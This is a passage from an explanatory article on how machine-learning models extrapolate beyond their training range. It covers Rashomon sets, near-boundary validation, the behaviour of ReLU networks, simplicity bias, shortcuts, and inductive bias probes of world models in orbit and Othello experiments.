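Many models can be about equally accurate on the same data. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. According to *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), a wide variety of datasets have many very different models that perform similarly. Researchers now use the term "Rashomon set" for the models whose error is within a chosen tolerance of the best model's error.

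A large Rashomon set, or set of near-optimal models, is harmless if its members all make the same predictions. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) therefore separates the number of near-optimal models from how much they disagree on individual inputs. Measuring disagreement this way may be incomplete for forecasts. *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) argues that comparing models one time point at a time cannot fully capture how their forecasts differ in overall course.

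D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many such models and nothing in it favours the one that will work in deployment. They illustrate this with a simulated epidemic. In a standard model, people catch a disease at a rate β and stay infectious for D days on average. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so only this difference can be estimated from the early case counts.

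Infections growing at a rate of 0.1 per day fit both a disease with a transmission rate β of 1.1 and an infectious period D of one day, and a disease with β = 0.15 and D = 20 days. In a city of a million people, the standard equations give a peak of about 4,300 people infected at once in the first case and about 300,000 in the second. D'Amour and colleagues generated their data from the same kind of model that they fitted, so the different forecasts were not caused by using the wrong model. The starting value of D, an arbitrary choice in the fitting procedure, determined the forecast. Epidemiologists address this with outside evidence, such as how long patients remain infectious.

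In the same paper, D'Amour and colleagues ran a larger test of whether in-range scores help to choose among such models. They built 1,000 models that predict eye pressure from genes, each using different representatives of groups of closely correlated genetic variants. The models' accuracy was similar on British test subjects but varied far more on people of other backgrounds. The rank correlation between the two scores was only 0.135, where 1 would mean that both tests ranked the models identically. With 1,000 models this estimate is fairly precise, so the British score did help to predict the other score, but only very weakly.

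Underspecification also makes it harder to show that one model is better than another. If two training runs of the same model can differ significantly, a similar difference between two models is weak evidence that one is better. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) proposes including variation between random seeds in the calculation, which raises the amount of evidence needed.

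### A limit on every in-range test

Aguilar and colleagues prove a limit on how well any test can choose between two observationally equivalent rules from in-range data. Suppose one of two known rules produced n measurements, each with normally distributed noise of typical size σ. Whatever method someone uses to decide which rule it was, its worst-case probability of being right is at most

Φ(t/2), where t = √n × ε / σ.

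Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below z. It is 0.5 when z is 0 and approaches 1 as z grows. The worst-case probability is the method's chance of being right under whichever of the two rules it handles less well. For example, a method that always answers "sine" has a worst-case probability of zero, because it is never right when the other rule is true.

Averaging n measurements reduces the noise from σ to σ/√n, and t is the difference between the two rules, ε, divided by this reduced noise. The formula has t/2 because the best cutoff for choosing between the rules is halfway between them.

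With ε = 0.01, σ = 0.2 and 100 measurements, t is 10 × 0.01 / 0.2 = 0.5. Since Φ(0.25) is about 0.60, the best possible test is right about 60% of the time, only slightly better than a coin toss. This limit rises to about 79% with 1,000 measurements and about 99% with 10,000, at which point it no longer constrains the test in practice. For the sine and its polynomial, where ε is 0.0016, a test that is right 95% of the time would need at least about 170,000 measurements at this noise level, but only about 420 if σ were 0.01.

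The limit applies to training error, to held-out error and to cross-validation, because all of them use only data from the training range.

### Why low noise may not be enough

Some rules are identical inside the training range. For example, a rule that follows the sine up to π and stays at 0 from there on has ε = 0, so t = 0 too. No test on in-range data can do better than chance at telling this rule from the sine, however many measurements it uses and however precise they are.

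Even when the rules do differ, the formula describes an easier problem than most modellers face, because it assumes that both rules are known exactly. A modeller usually compares families of rules with adjustable coefficients, and fitting those coefficients brings the wrong family closer to the data. For example, a degree-9 polynomial with free coefficients can follow the sine between −π and π more closely than the Taylor polynomial does. Cross-validation then has to rank the families by very small differences in error. Aguilar and colleagues acknowledge that their own experiments have too little noise for the limit to matter, yet cross-validation still made mistakes.

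The limit on in-range tests arises with only two possible rules, whereas the no-free-lunch theorems need a vast set of them and no longer apply once we assume that the true rule is smooth or simple. The sine and the polynomial are both smooth and have short formulas, so that assumption excludes neither. Assuming that the process repeats would exclude the polynomial, but the in-range data don't show whether it repeats.

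A few measurements beyond π would quickly distinguish the sine from the polynomial, but in the no-free-lunch setting, additional measurements would give no information about the inputs that remain unseen.

### Testing on a strip beyond the edge

Aguilar and colleagues turn this into a procedure, near-boundary validation:

1. List the candidates. Each is a combination of an input format, an output format and a type of model.
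2. Set aside the data in a strip just beyond the region used for fitting. If nobody can collect new data there, the outermost part of the existing data can serve as the strip.
3. Make the strip at least √3 × ε / r wide, where r is the rate at which the candidates move apart beyond the edge.
4. Fit each candidate to the inner data only, measure its error on the strip, and choose the one with the lowest error.

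The strip must be at least √3 × ε / r wide, where ε is the most the candidates can typically differ inside the training range and r is the minimum rate at which they separate beyond its edge. At a distance u beyond the edge, they differ by at least ru, so the squared difference averages at least r²w²/3 over a strip of width w. The typical difference on the strip is therefore at least rw/√3, which equals ε at the minimum width. If ε is 0.01 and the candidates separate by 0.05 per unit of distance, the strip must be at least 0.35 units wide. A modeller can estimate ε and r by comparing the fitted candidates with each other before collecting any data from the strip.

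To test the procedure, Aguilar and colleagues ran 300 trials with noisy data from a sine function. Each trial had 200 training points between −π and 0 and a strip of 100 points between 0 and π. The four candidates were a sine-cosine formula, polynomials of degree 7 and 9, and a straight line. Near-boundary validation chose the sine-cosine formula in all 300 trials. Cross-validation on the training points chose it in 244 (81.3%) and chose one of the two polynomials in the other 56. When they varied the noise from 0.001 to 1, near-boundary validation still chose the sine-cosine formula 100% of the time, and cross-validation chose it about 80% of the time.

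This comparison favors the strip, which was as wide as the whole training range and supplied 100 points that cross-validation never used. Aguilar and colleagues therefore repeated the test with narrower strips. The formula gave a minimum width of 0.017, about half a percent of the training range. Testing on a strip 0.02 wide identified the best candidate only 57% to 69% of the time, depending on the number of points, which is worse than cross-validation. At a width of 0.16, or 5% of the training range, the success rate was 82% with 25 points and 90% with 100. At 0.64, or 20%, it was about 99%.

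So the formula is a poor guide to how wide the strip should be. It guarantees that the candidates differ by at least ε on the strip, but a few noisy points may not be enough to detect a difference of that size. A better guide is t, calculated from the number of points in the strip, the typical difference between the candidates there, and the noise. Across 144 combinations of width, number of points and noise, the strip beat cross-validation in all 71 cases where t was at least 6, and in only four of the other 73. With 25 points and noise of 0.01, a t of 6 requires a typical difference of 0.012. The threshold of 6 comes from this experiment and could differ for other candidates or another scoring method.

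*Learning Equations for Extrapolation and Control* (2018) identified the right formula among more than a hundred candidates using about 40 points from the extrapolation region. This suggests that a modest number of points can be enough when the wrong candidates make large errors there.

### Choosing what to hold out

Real data have edges in many directions, and testing a model just beyond one edge gives little information about how it performs beyond the others. A model of a fusion reactor might be reliable at higher currents but unreliable in larger machines. *Power-law-anchored residual learning for H-mode energy confinement time in tokamaks* (2026), which predicts how long such reactors hold their heat, therefore scores candidate models on training data near the edge in the direction of the planned extrapolation. It also scores them on a random sample, but that test alone would not reveal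 which models get worse near that edge.

*Skaling* (2026) applies the idea to scaling laws, the formulas that predict a language model's error from its size and the amount of its training data. It scores each formula separately on larger models, on more data, and on the largest models trained on the most data.

For maps of environmental conditions, the main consideration in testing is distance from the training points. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (2026) treats interpolation and extrapolation as two ends of a continuum. It recommends choosing held-out points whose distances from the training points match those of the places where the model will be used. Random splits are suitable if the training points are scattered at random over the whole area, but they make the test too easy if the model will be used far from the training points.

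Holding out more data from the edge of the training range leaves less to learn from. *FLUXtrapolation* (2026), a benchmark for predicting the exchange of gases and energy between ecosystems and the air, sets aside data from 2018 to prepare for predictions about later years. It sets aside 20 measuring sites, about a tenth of the total, to prepare for predictions about new places and temperatures.

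If a modeller keeps adjusting a model until it does well on the same strip, its score there will be too optimistic, as with any other held-out data. *Robust extrapolation using physics-related activation functions in neural networks for nuclear masses* (2025) avoids this by dividing the outermost known nuclei into two groups, one for choosing a model and one for the final test. Of 2,548 measured masses, it uses 1,736 for training, 435 for evaluation inside the range and 377 for evaluation at the edge.

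### When the strip fails

Validating a model near the edge of its training range requires data from that region, and sometimes none can be set aside. *Informed Equation Learning* (2021) found that including extrapolation points in model selection helped with its harder test equations. For its two real datasets, however, it used a selection criterion based only on in-range data, because extrapolation points might not be available in practice.

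The method also fails if the rules give different answers only beyond the strip. Suppose the true rule rounds down to a multiple of ten, the training inputs run from 0 to 6, and the strip covers 7 to 9. "Always 0" is right across the strip but wrong at 10. Likewise, an extra week of early case counts would fit both epidemics, because their curves stay together until the smaller outbreak starts to run short of people to infect. A wider strip would help in either case, but a modeller who doesn't know where the rules start to differ cannot know how wide to make it.

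## How architecture and simplicity preferences shape extrapolation

A modeller can use a neural network's design to predict some of its behaviour outside the training range, even without data from beyond it. Much depends on the activation function that each unit applies to its input. A common choice, the ReLU (rectified linear unit), returns its input if positive and 0 otherwise, so its graph is two straight lines that meet at a corner.

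### Straight lines beyond the data

A ReLU unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies the ReLU. When a network of these units has a single input number, its output is a chain of straight segments that meet at breakpoints. Adding or stacking units creates more breakpoints, but the segments stay straight. In a network with one hidden layer (one layer of units between input and output), each unit adds at most one breakpoint. Beyond the last breakpoint on either side, the output continues in a straight line without limit. With several inputs, the segments become flat pieces of a surface, and the outermost pieces also extend without limit.

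Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, work this out for f(x) = x². Suppose two neighbouring breakpoints lie on the curve at a and b, a distance h apart. The segment between them is (a + b)x − ab, and it exceeds the curve by

(a + b)x − ab − x² = (x − a)(b − x)

Halfway between the breakpoints both brackets equal h/2, so the largest error is h²/4. Halving the spacing cuts this error to a quarter. Other smooth curves behave the same way, with a larger error where they bend more sharply.

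Suppose the training range ends at x = 3, with a breakpoint there. Beyond that point the network continues its last segment, and by the same formula it falls short of the curve by (x − 3)(x − 3 + h). This gap is more than (x − 3)², however small h is.

| Spacing of breakpoints | Largest error inside the range | Error at x = 6 | Error at x = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 12 | 756 |
| 0.1 | 0.0025 | 9.3 | 732 |
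| 0.01 | 0.000025 | 9.03 | 729 |

Making the fit 10,000 times better inside the range reduces the error at x = 30 by less than 4%.

More training data from the same range also has a limited effect. Rocha and colleagues trained networks with twelve hidden units on x² between −3 and 3. Going from 5 training points to 150 cut the error from 0.399 to 0.052, but the number of breakpoints in use rose only from 10 to 12. The extra data mostly improved the placement of the breakpoints.

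A ReLU network can extrapolate perfectly if the true function also consists of straight pieces and the training data include all its corners. The function |x| has one corner, at 0, and a network trained on an interval around 0 continues it with essentially no error. A sawtooth with 50 teeth also consists of straight pieces, but a network trained on three of them will not reproduce the other 47.

Other activation functions fail differently. The sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that levels off at both ends, so a sigmoid network trained on x² levels off too. In the experiment, its output levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, although the training values stopped at 9. The GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU that is common in transformers, is nearly flat on one side and nearly straight on the other. A trained GELU network usually contains units facing both ways, so it need not level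 off on either side. In 14 of 15 trained networks, the output kept growing in both directions. One of them gave about 1,100 at x = 200, where the correct value is 40,000.

### Two older theorems and their scope

A ReLU network has a finite number of breakpoints, so its output must eventually become straight, but the last breakpoint could lie far beyond the data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that the output straightens quickly. Along any line leading away from the origin, the difference between its slope and its final slope shrinks at least as fast as one over the distance. The proof covers networks with one hidden layer, trained on squared error in an idealised limit of infinite width and infinitely small training steps. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, the predictions were almost perfectly straight just outside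 the training range.

Their second theorem shows that, given enough data, the same idealised network learns a linear function everywhere if the training inputs extend in every direction from the origin. In experiments, the errors were much larger when one input had stayed constant during training or had taken only positive values. A ReLU network can therefore extrapolate badly even when the true function is linear.

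Xu and colleagues also found that networks extrapolate better when the activation function resembles the target function. With squaring as the activation, a two-layer network extrapolated a quadratic function well, but a four-layer network did not, because squaring repeatedly produces higher powers.

Hein and colleagues showed that ReLU classifiers can become arbitrarily confident far from the data. They compute a score for each class and convert the scores into probabilities. In the network's outermost linear regions, the gap between two scores generally grows at a constant rate as the input moves further away. With two classes, a gap of 5 gives the leading class a probability of 99.3%, and a gap of 10 gives it 99.995%. Confidence therefore rises with distance, without any new evidence about the input's class.

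Neither result describes every network. In experiments by Kang and colleagues on eight datasets, networks with high-dimensional inputs, such as images, tended towards a constant prediction as the inputs became less familiar. This constant was close to the single prediction that would minimise average training error. Many networks also rescale their internal signals to a standard range, which stops the signals from growing. Rocha and colleagues therefore limit their claim of unbounded error to networks that can output any number and do not rescale their signals. They add that the constant prediction may be the more dangerous failure, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible middling value than an absurd one.

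### Which components an output depends on

Most systems combine fitted networks with fixed calculations, and the fitted parts do not limit every output. Rocha and colleagues propose that an output inherits the limits of every fitted component on its inference path, the chain of calculations from the input to that output. Fitted components outside that path do not affect how the output extrapolates.

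One illustration uses points in a plane and a target, 1/r², that depends only on the distance r from the centre. The rotation-invariant model calculates r exactly from the coordinates and passes only r to a fitted network. Moving a point around the centre changes its angle but not r, so the network receives the same input, but moving it outwards gives the network a value of r that was not in its training data.

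The model with the built-in symmetry had an error of 0.049 on familiar inputs and 0.046 at unseen angles, but 4.88 at unseen radii, about a hundred times higher. An ordinary network without the symmetry did better at unseen radii, with an error of 2.42, so the symmetry gave no protection there.

Both models were ensembles, groups of separately trained networks whose disagreement is used to estimate uncertainty. At unseen radii, the disagreement among the ordinary networks was only 9% of their error, because they all extrapolated in similar straight lines and made similar errors.

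Applying the rule requires only a diagram of the system. In a transformer, each block contains a small fitted network that feeds into the output, so the rule offers no general protection. By contrast, a network that only suggests formulas for a search program to try plays no part in the final predictions, which come from the formula the program selects. That formula may be wrong, but a person can read and check it.

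The rule shows where a system could fail but not how badly. The error may be small or absent if a fitted component has learned a function that happens to stay correct beyond its training range, as with |x|, or if the new inputs are only slightly outside that range.

### When an approximation is good enough

Rocha and colleagues also make the stronger claim that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if it is exact, meaning that its parts and operations correspond to those of the process that generated the data, so that the two agree on every possible input. An exact model need not use symbols or yes-or-no values. For example, calculating a probability by multiplying and adding known probabilities is exact. Rounding a fitted network's output to "yes" or "no" does not make the network exact.

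They say this is not a theorem, and they would consider it refuted by a fitted model that, on new inputs chosen by an adversary, exactly matches a process that is not piecewise linear. But requiring exact agreement everywhere rules out approximations almost by definition. Someone deciding whether to use a system usually needs its error to stay below some tolerance on a limited range of inputs.

By that standard, exactness is often unnecessary. General relativity replaced Newton's law of gravity, but the law's best-known failure in the solar system is a discrepancy of 43 arcseconds per century in Mercury's orbit. A ReLU network with closely spaced breakpoints stays within about 0.25 of x² as far as x = 3.5, half a unit beyond its training data. If the true process levels off, a sigmoid network, which also levels off, can't be very far wrong.

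Image classifiers are a practical example, because nobody has an exact rule for what makes a photograph show a dog. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, trained a version of CLIP, an image model from OpenAI, on ordinary photographs and tested it on five collections that differed from them, including one of sketches. It averaged 53.7% correct, where random guessing would score below 1%. (CLIP had already learned from a vast number of pictures, probably including sketches, so not all of this is extrapolation.)

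The case for exactness is stronger when a system feeds its own outputs back in, as in a simulation with many steps. Suppose each step adds an error of at most ε and multiplies any error it receives by at most L. After n steps, the total error is at most

ε × (1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹)

With ε = 0.0001 and 20 steps, this limit is 0.0002 if L is 0.5, 0.002 if L is 1, and about 105 if L is 2. If every step is exact, ε is zero and the total stays at zero for any L. The calculation also assumes that ε holds for every input the steps receive. If early errors push later steps outside their training range, ε can grow.

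An approximation is reasonable for inputs near the training data, simulations of a few steps, or processes that damp errors. For inputs far from the training data, or long simulations of processes that amplify errors, a buyer should ask which parts of the calculation are exact.

### How researchers measure simplicity bias

Training tends to select one of the simpler rules that a network can represent and that fit its data, a tendency called simplicity bias. Goldblum and colleagues based their reply to the no-free-lunch theorems on one measure of simplicity, the length of the shortest program. Experimenters use substitutes because this length can't be computed in general.

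In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measure the total variation of a network's output. They take two training inputs, move in small steps along the straight line between them, and add up the absolute changes in the output. The total variation is 1 if the output rises steadily from 0 to 1, and 3 if it rises from 0 to 1, drops back to 0 and rises to 1 again.

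Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, object that this confuses complicated functions with large outputs. A steep straight line has high total variation but is simple. For images, they instead compare the output's sensitivity to coarse changes, such as broad areas of light and dark, with its sensitivity to fine detail. In one set of CLIP models with increasingly smooth activation functions, the ratio of coarse to fine sensitivity rose from 1.59 to 2.42, while a score based on total variation stayed at 0.31 or 0.32.

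Zhang and colleagues use a measure called effective degree, which is also computed along the line between two inputs. They fit a sum of polynomials to the output along that line, multiply the size of each coefficient by the degree of its polynomial, and add up the results. Across 27 training configurations of an image network, effective degree tracked the gap between training and test accuracy better than several established measures, although the researchers reported the best-performing variant of each measure.

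All of these measures use inputs on or near lines between known examples. They can show that a network behaves simply there, but they do not test how it behaves further out.

A preference for simplicity still often helps, because noise in the training data is rarely simple. Zhang and colleagues added effective degree to the training loss to penalise complicated functions. This raised CLIP's average score on the five altered collections from 53.7% to 55.3%, with gains on each of them, but training took roughly twice as long.

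The best strength of the bias depends on the task, and a change that helps under one kind of shift can hurt under another. Chang and colleagues smoothed the activation function of a CLIP model before training it on small photographs of animals and vehicles. The smoothing raised the model's accuracy on a newly collected test set from 90.2% to 92.3%, but lowered it from 41.2% to 26.6% on images that a standard attack had subtly altered to cause mistakes.

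### Shortcuts

A simple rule can also be a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the answer in training but not in later use. Zhang and colleagues tested this by joining an image of a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or a truck. In training, the digit and the vehicle always indicated the same answer. A network trained in the usual way was right 99.85% of the time on new pairs of the same kind. When the experimenters chose the digits at random, its accuracy fell to 48%, about the same as guessing. Choosing the vehicles at random instead made no difference. The network was using only the digit, which is easier to recognise than the vehicle.

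The simplicity penalty did not help; the corresponding scores with it were 99.90% and 47.95%. This is unsurprising because the digit rule is simpler and fits the data. The same behaviour would have been correct if the digit had been the reliable feature and the vehicle an accident of the training set.

Teney and colleagues tried to change the preference by learning the activation function. They represented it as a chain of points, typically about 50, so that it could take almost any shape. An inner loop trained a network while keeping the function fixed. An outer loop then adjusted the function to reduce the network's error on separate validation data, and the process started again with new random weights.

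For ordinary image classification, a search for a better activation function that started from the ReLU ended close to the GELU, with hardly any gain in accuracy. Teney and colleagues suggest that researchers had already tuned their networks to such tasks by trial and error. On other problems the learned functions did much better, usually by making the networks less simple. Across 16 tables of real-world data, they closed the gap between neural networks and decision trees, which handle abrupt changes well. On 22 arithmetic-like tasks, a single activation function learned from all of them averaged 61.5% accuracy, against 19.9% for the ReLU. The networks were small, and the method takes too much computation to apply directly to large ones.

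Learned activation functions could also steer networks away from a shortcut. On images that combined digits and photographs from ten classes, a ReLU network relied entirely on the digits, but an activation function learned for the purpose made it rely more on the photographs. To learn that function, Teney and colleagues needed validation images in which only the photograph predicted the answer, so they had to know which feature was reliable. With enough training, the network still went back to relying mainly on the digits.

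### How the amount of data changes the preferred feature

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer an account of when a network will use a shortcut. They treat learning as an attempt to describe the correct answers in as few bits as possible. The description has a fixed cost, the bits needed to state the rule, and a cost per example, the bits needed to correct what the rule gets wrong or leaves uncertain. With N examples, the total is

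bits for the rule + N × bits per example

Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to state and another 0.5 bits per example to encode the data, while a reliable rule takes 1,000 bits and 0.2 bits per example. A third rule, which exploits an intricate quirk of the training set, takes 10,000 bits but only 0.1 bits per example. A learner that picks the shortest total description would use the shortcut up to 3,000 examples, the reliable rule between 3,000 and 90,000, and the third rule beyond that.

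Marty and colleagues tested both switches on networks that classified handwritten digits by whether they were below 5. In the first test, a digit's colour predicted the right answer 75% of the time, and its shape predicted it every time. The networks relied on colour when trained on few examples and on shape when trained on more.

In the second test, 15% of the labels were wrong, so shape could predict only 85% of them. Colour and a column of pixels at the edge of each image together predicted every label, including the wrong ones. The meaning of the colours was reversed in half the images, and a network had to memorise 100 pixel patterns to tell which meaning applied. The networks relied on shape when trained on a moderate number of examples, but switched to colour and the pixel patterns when trained on many. That switch improves accuracy on the training distribution but makes the network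 unreliable wherever the patterns differ.

Across many versions of the two tests, the predicted and observed numbers of examples at the switch correlated at 0.976, though the real networks switched more gradually than the theory predicts. The experiments used only small networks and tiny images, and each prediction required training extra networks on data in which only one feature was informative. The theory can't yet predict how many examples are too many for a real dataset, where nobody has a complete list of the features. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that more data of the same kind will always make a system safer to use elsewhere.

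### Preferring simple rules without excluding others

In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) argues for a soft bias towards simple rules, rather than a hard restriction such as allowing only straight lines. A soft bias allows a very wide range of rules but penalises some more than others. His main example is a high-degree polynomial trained with a penalty on the coefficient of each power xʲ, equal to γʲ times the square of the coefficient, where γ is greater than 1. If γ is 2, a coefficient of 1 adds a penalty of 2 on x and 1,024 on x¹⁰. Training then uses the higher powers only where they improve the fit enough to outweigh the penalty.

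Wilson compared a penalised 15th-degree polynomial with an unpenalised one and a quadratic on three problems of different complexity. The penalised polynomial did as well as or better than both at every training set size.

The same idea applies to symmetry. Wilson describes earlier experiments in which networks with a soft preference for rotational symmetry often needed only a little data to match networks with the symmetry built in. When the symmetry was only approximate or absent, the networks with the soft preference did much better.

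This is a good argument for soft biases inside the training range, where Wilson's mathematical guarantee for them also applies. Outside that range, a small error left by a soft bias can grow. Suppose the truth is a straight line and noise in the data leaves a coefficient of 0.0001 on x⁵. Between −1 and 1, this changes the prediction by at most 0.0001. At x = 10 it changes it by 10, and at x = 100 by a million. A model restricted to straight lines cannot make this error, but if the x⁵ term is real, its prediction at x = 100 will be wrong by a million.

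Softening a symmetry has a similar drawback under the rule that Rocha and colleagues propose. In their radial example, the network did not take the angle as input, so its error could not depend on the angle. A network with only a soft preference for rotational symmetry does take the angle as input, so its accuracy at unseen angles depends on how close training brought it to exact symmetry.

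## Testing whether a model has learned the underlying law

A diagram of a system shows which fitted parts an output depends on, but not which rule those parts have learned. Accurate predictions don't show this either. In the 17th century Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus, which let him predict their positions very well. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also governs falling objects and the paths of comets. A network that predicts orbits might have learned something like Kepler's account, something like Newton's, or neither. The difference matters when someone uses the network for anything other than predicting orbits.

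*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test called an inductive bias probe. A tester gives a learner a little data and looks at how it fills in the rest to find out which rules it favours.

### The procedure and its two scores

The probe compares a learned model with a world model, which is a description of the states an environment can be in and how they change. It has four steps:

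1. Postulate a world model, and work out which state each input leads to.
2. Generate many small datasets in which the output depends only on the state. In the simplest version, each state gets a 0 or a 1 at random.
3. Adapt a fresh copy of the learned model to each dataset, for example by fine-tuning it (training it further from its pretrained weights).
4. Collect each copy's predictions for other inputs, and check whether these also depend only on the state.

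The probe scores predictions on pairs of inputs instead of measuring accuracy, because a small dataset can be consistent with several answers. The score for respecting state is the probability that two inputs get the same prediction if they lead to the same state. The score for distinguishing state is the probability that two inputs get different predictions if they lead to different states.

A lamp with a single button can serve as an example. An input is a sequence of presses (P) and waits (W). The lamp starts off, so it is on after an odd number of presses. Each small dataset contains the examples P, which leaves the lamp on, and PPW, which leaves it off. Their outputs, a and b, are each 0 or 1 at random, so there are four equally likely datasets. The tester then asks for predictions on PPP and PWW, which leave the lamp on, and on PWP and PPWW, which leave it off.

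A learner that tracks the lamp predicts a for both "on" sequences and b for both "off" sequences. It scores 1 for respecting state. Since a and b differ in only two of the four datasets, it scores 0.5 for distinguishing state, the maximum for a state-tracking learner here.

A learner that uses only the last event fits the examples just as well, because P ends in a press and PPW ends in a wait. But it predicts a for PPP and PWP, and b for PWW and PPWW. Each pair of sequences with the same state gets the same prediction in only half the datasets. Of the four pairs with different states, two always get the same prediction and two do so in half the datasets. The average is 0.75, so the score for distinguishing state is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25.

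| What the learner goes by | Respecting state | Distinguishing state | Both, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of the lamp | 1 | 0.5 | 1 and 1 |
| Last event | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 and 0.5 |
| Nothing (same answer every time) | 1 | 0 | 1 and 0 |
| A coin toss for each input | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 and 1 |

The last column rescales the scores so that a perfect learner gets 1 on each, as Vafa and colleagues do with their results. The probe needs both scores because a learner can get 1 on either without having learned anything about the lamp, as the bottom two rows show.

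Planets rarely share exactly the same state, so the orbit version of the test uses degrees of similarity. It compares the model with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state. When the oracle makes similar predictions for two inputs across the datasets, the model under test should too.

### The orbit experiment

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each. They recorded the position of every body at intervals of a week or six months, and divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins. They then trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next bin, as a language model predicts the next word. The training set contained 20 billion tokens, the units of data the network reads.

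The predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the correct values on held-out solar systems (R² above 0.9999). A hundred steps ahead, their squared error was about a thousandth of the squared error from assuming that the planet had stayed where it was.

Under Newton's laws, the state of an orbit consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. For the probe, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer on 100 small datasets whose outputs were simple functions of this state. The resulting networks, however, made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

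They also tested a quantity from the physics textbook. The force between a planet and its sun is proportional to

m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance, so doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. After fine-tuning on the true forces at 1% of the points along the orbits of our own solar system, the transformer predicted the remaining forces poorly.

For a larger test, they fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in about 9,000 solar systems and tested it on 1,000 others. The positions alone don't reveal a planet's mass, because a light planet's mass hardly affects its orbit. The fine-tuning data therefore included two labelled points from each test system. Only the distance changes along an orbit, so anyone who knew Newton's law could use one of those points to work out the force at every other point.

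Vafa and colleagues then used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits the predictions. They ran it on five samples of test systems and got five different formulas, including cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). Three of the five left out the distance. For a second transformer, trained only on pairs of bodies with similar masses, the regression gave m₁/eʳ, in which the force does weaken with distance.

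These formulas don't show what the network calculates internally. The search always returns a formula, and if the predictions follow no simple law, it can easily return a different odd one each time. The control experiment is better evidence. Vafa and colleagues gave the true states to a nearest-neighbour method, which predicts from the most similar labelled cases, and the same search recovered Newton's law from all five samples, so the labels and the search were good enough. But the nearest-neighbour method received the masses and distances directly, whereas the transformer had to work them out from a list of positions. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the transformer failed to work them out or failed to use them.

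### Counters on a line and Othello boards

Vafa and colleagues ran the simpler version of the probe on two environments with a finite number of states. In one, a counter moves along a line of up to five positions. It can go left, right or stay put, but cannot go past either end. The other is the board game Othello, in which each move places a disc and flips some of the opponent's. The training data contained only lists of moves, which for Othello came from 20 million games.

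All the networks learned to play by the rules. Their top prediction was a legal move 100% of the time on the five-position line and at least 99.2% of the time in Othello. Their probe scores were much less impressive:

| Network | Line, respecting | Line, distinguishing | Othello, respecting | Othello, distinguishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
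| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Transformer, no pretraining | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

The transformer did worst on the line task. The other four architectures carry a running summary of the sequence from step to step, which suits a task that amounts to keeping count. All the networks scored higher on shorter lines.

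Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks grouped together states with the same legal next moves, instead of telling each state apart. Positions 2, 3 and 4 on the line all allow the same three moves, and two different Othello boards can also allow the same moves. To test this, they split the score for distinguishing states into two parts. In Othello, the transformer scored 0.63 on pairs of boards with different legal moves, but only 0.46 on pairs of different boards with the same legal moves. All five architectures scored higher on pairs with different legal moves, both on the line and in Othello. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the whole board, the reconstructions often had discs of the wrong colour but still allowed exactly the right set of moves.

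A network trained to name a legal next move gets no immediate reward for telling apart two boards that allow the same moves. The boards may allow different moves later, but a transformer can go back over the whole game at each step and work out the legal moves then.

The last row of the table counts against the probe. On Othello, a transformer without any pretraining scored as well as the pretrained one for respecting state and better for distinguishing it. Yet when Vafa and colleagues trained both to judge which colour had more discs on the board, the pretrained transformer was right 95.6% of the time and the other 75.4%. Across all the networks, a ratio combining the two scores did rise with accuracy on three such tasks, with correlations of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96, but there were very few networks.

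The scores also depend on how much data the tester supplies. With 10 examples per dataset, the pretrained transformer scored 0.86 for respecting state and 0.36 for distinguishing it. With 500 examples, it scored 0.58 and 0.85. The scores are useful for comparing networks under the same conditions, but there is no threshold at which a network counts as having learned the game.

### Information that a network contains but may not use

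A more common way to look for a world model is to search the network's internal signals. A linear probe is a weighted sum of those signals, with weights chosen to match some quantity, such as the colour of the disc on a given square. If the sum matches well on new inputs, the signals contain that information in a simple form.

The result can depend on how the tester describes the state. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examines Othello-GPT, an earlier transformer trained on Othello moves. A linear probe for whether each square was black, white or empty was right 74.5% of the time, no better than a method that tracks where discs were placed but ignores all flips. A linear probe for whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent was right about 99% of the time. The inductive bias probe avoids this problem because it uses only whether two boards are the same or different.

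Linear probes also can't show that the network uses the information they find. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) compared the true board, the board that a probe read from the network's signals, and the moves that the network treated as possible over 15,000 games. The probe's board agreed with the true board better than either agreed with the network's moves. So the network contained more accurate information about the board than it used to choose moves.

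### How three assumptions change what the network learns

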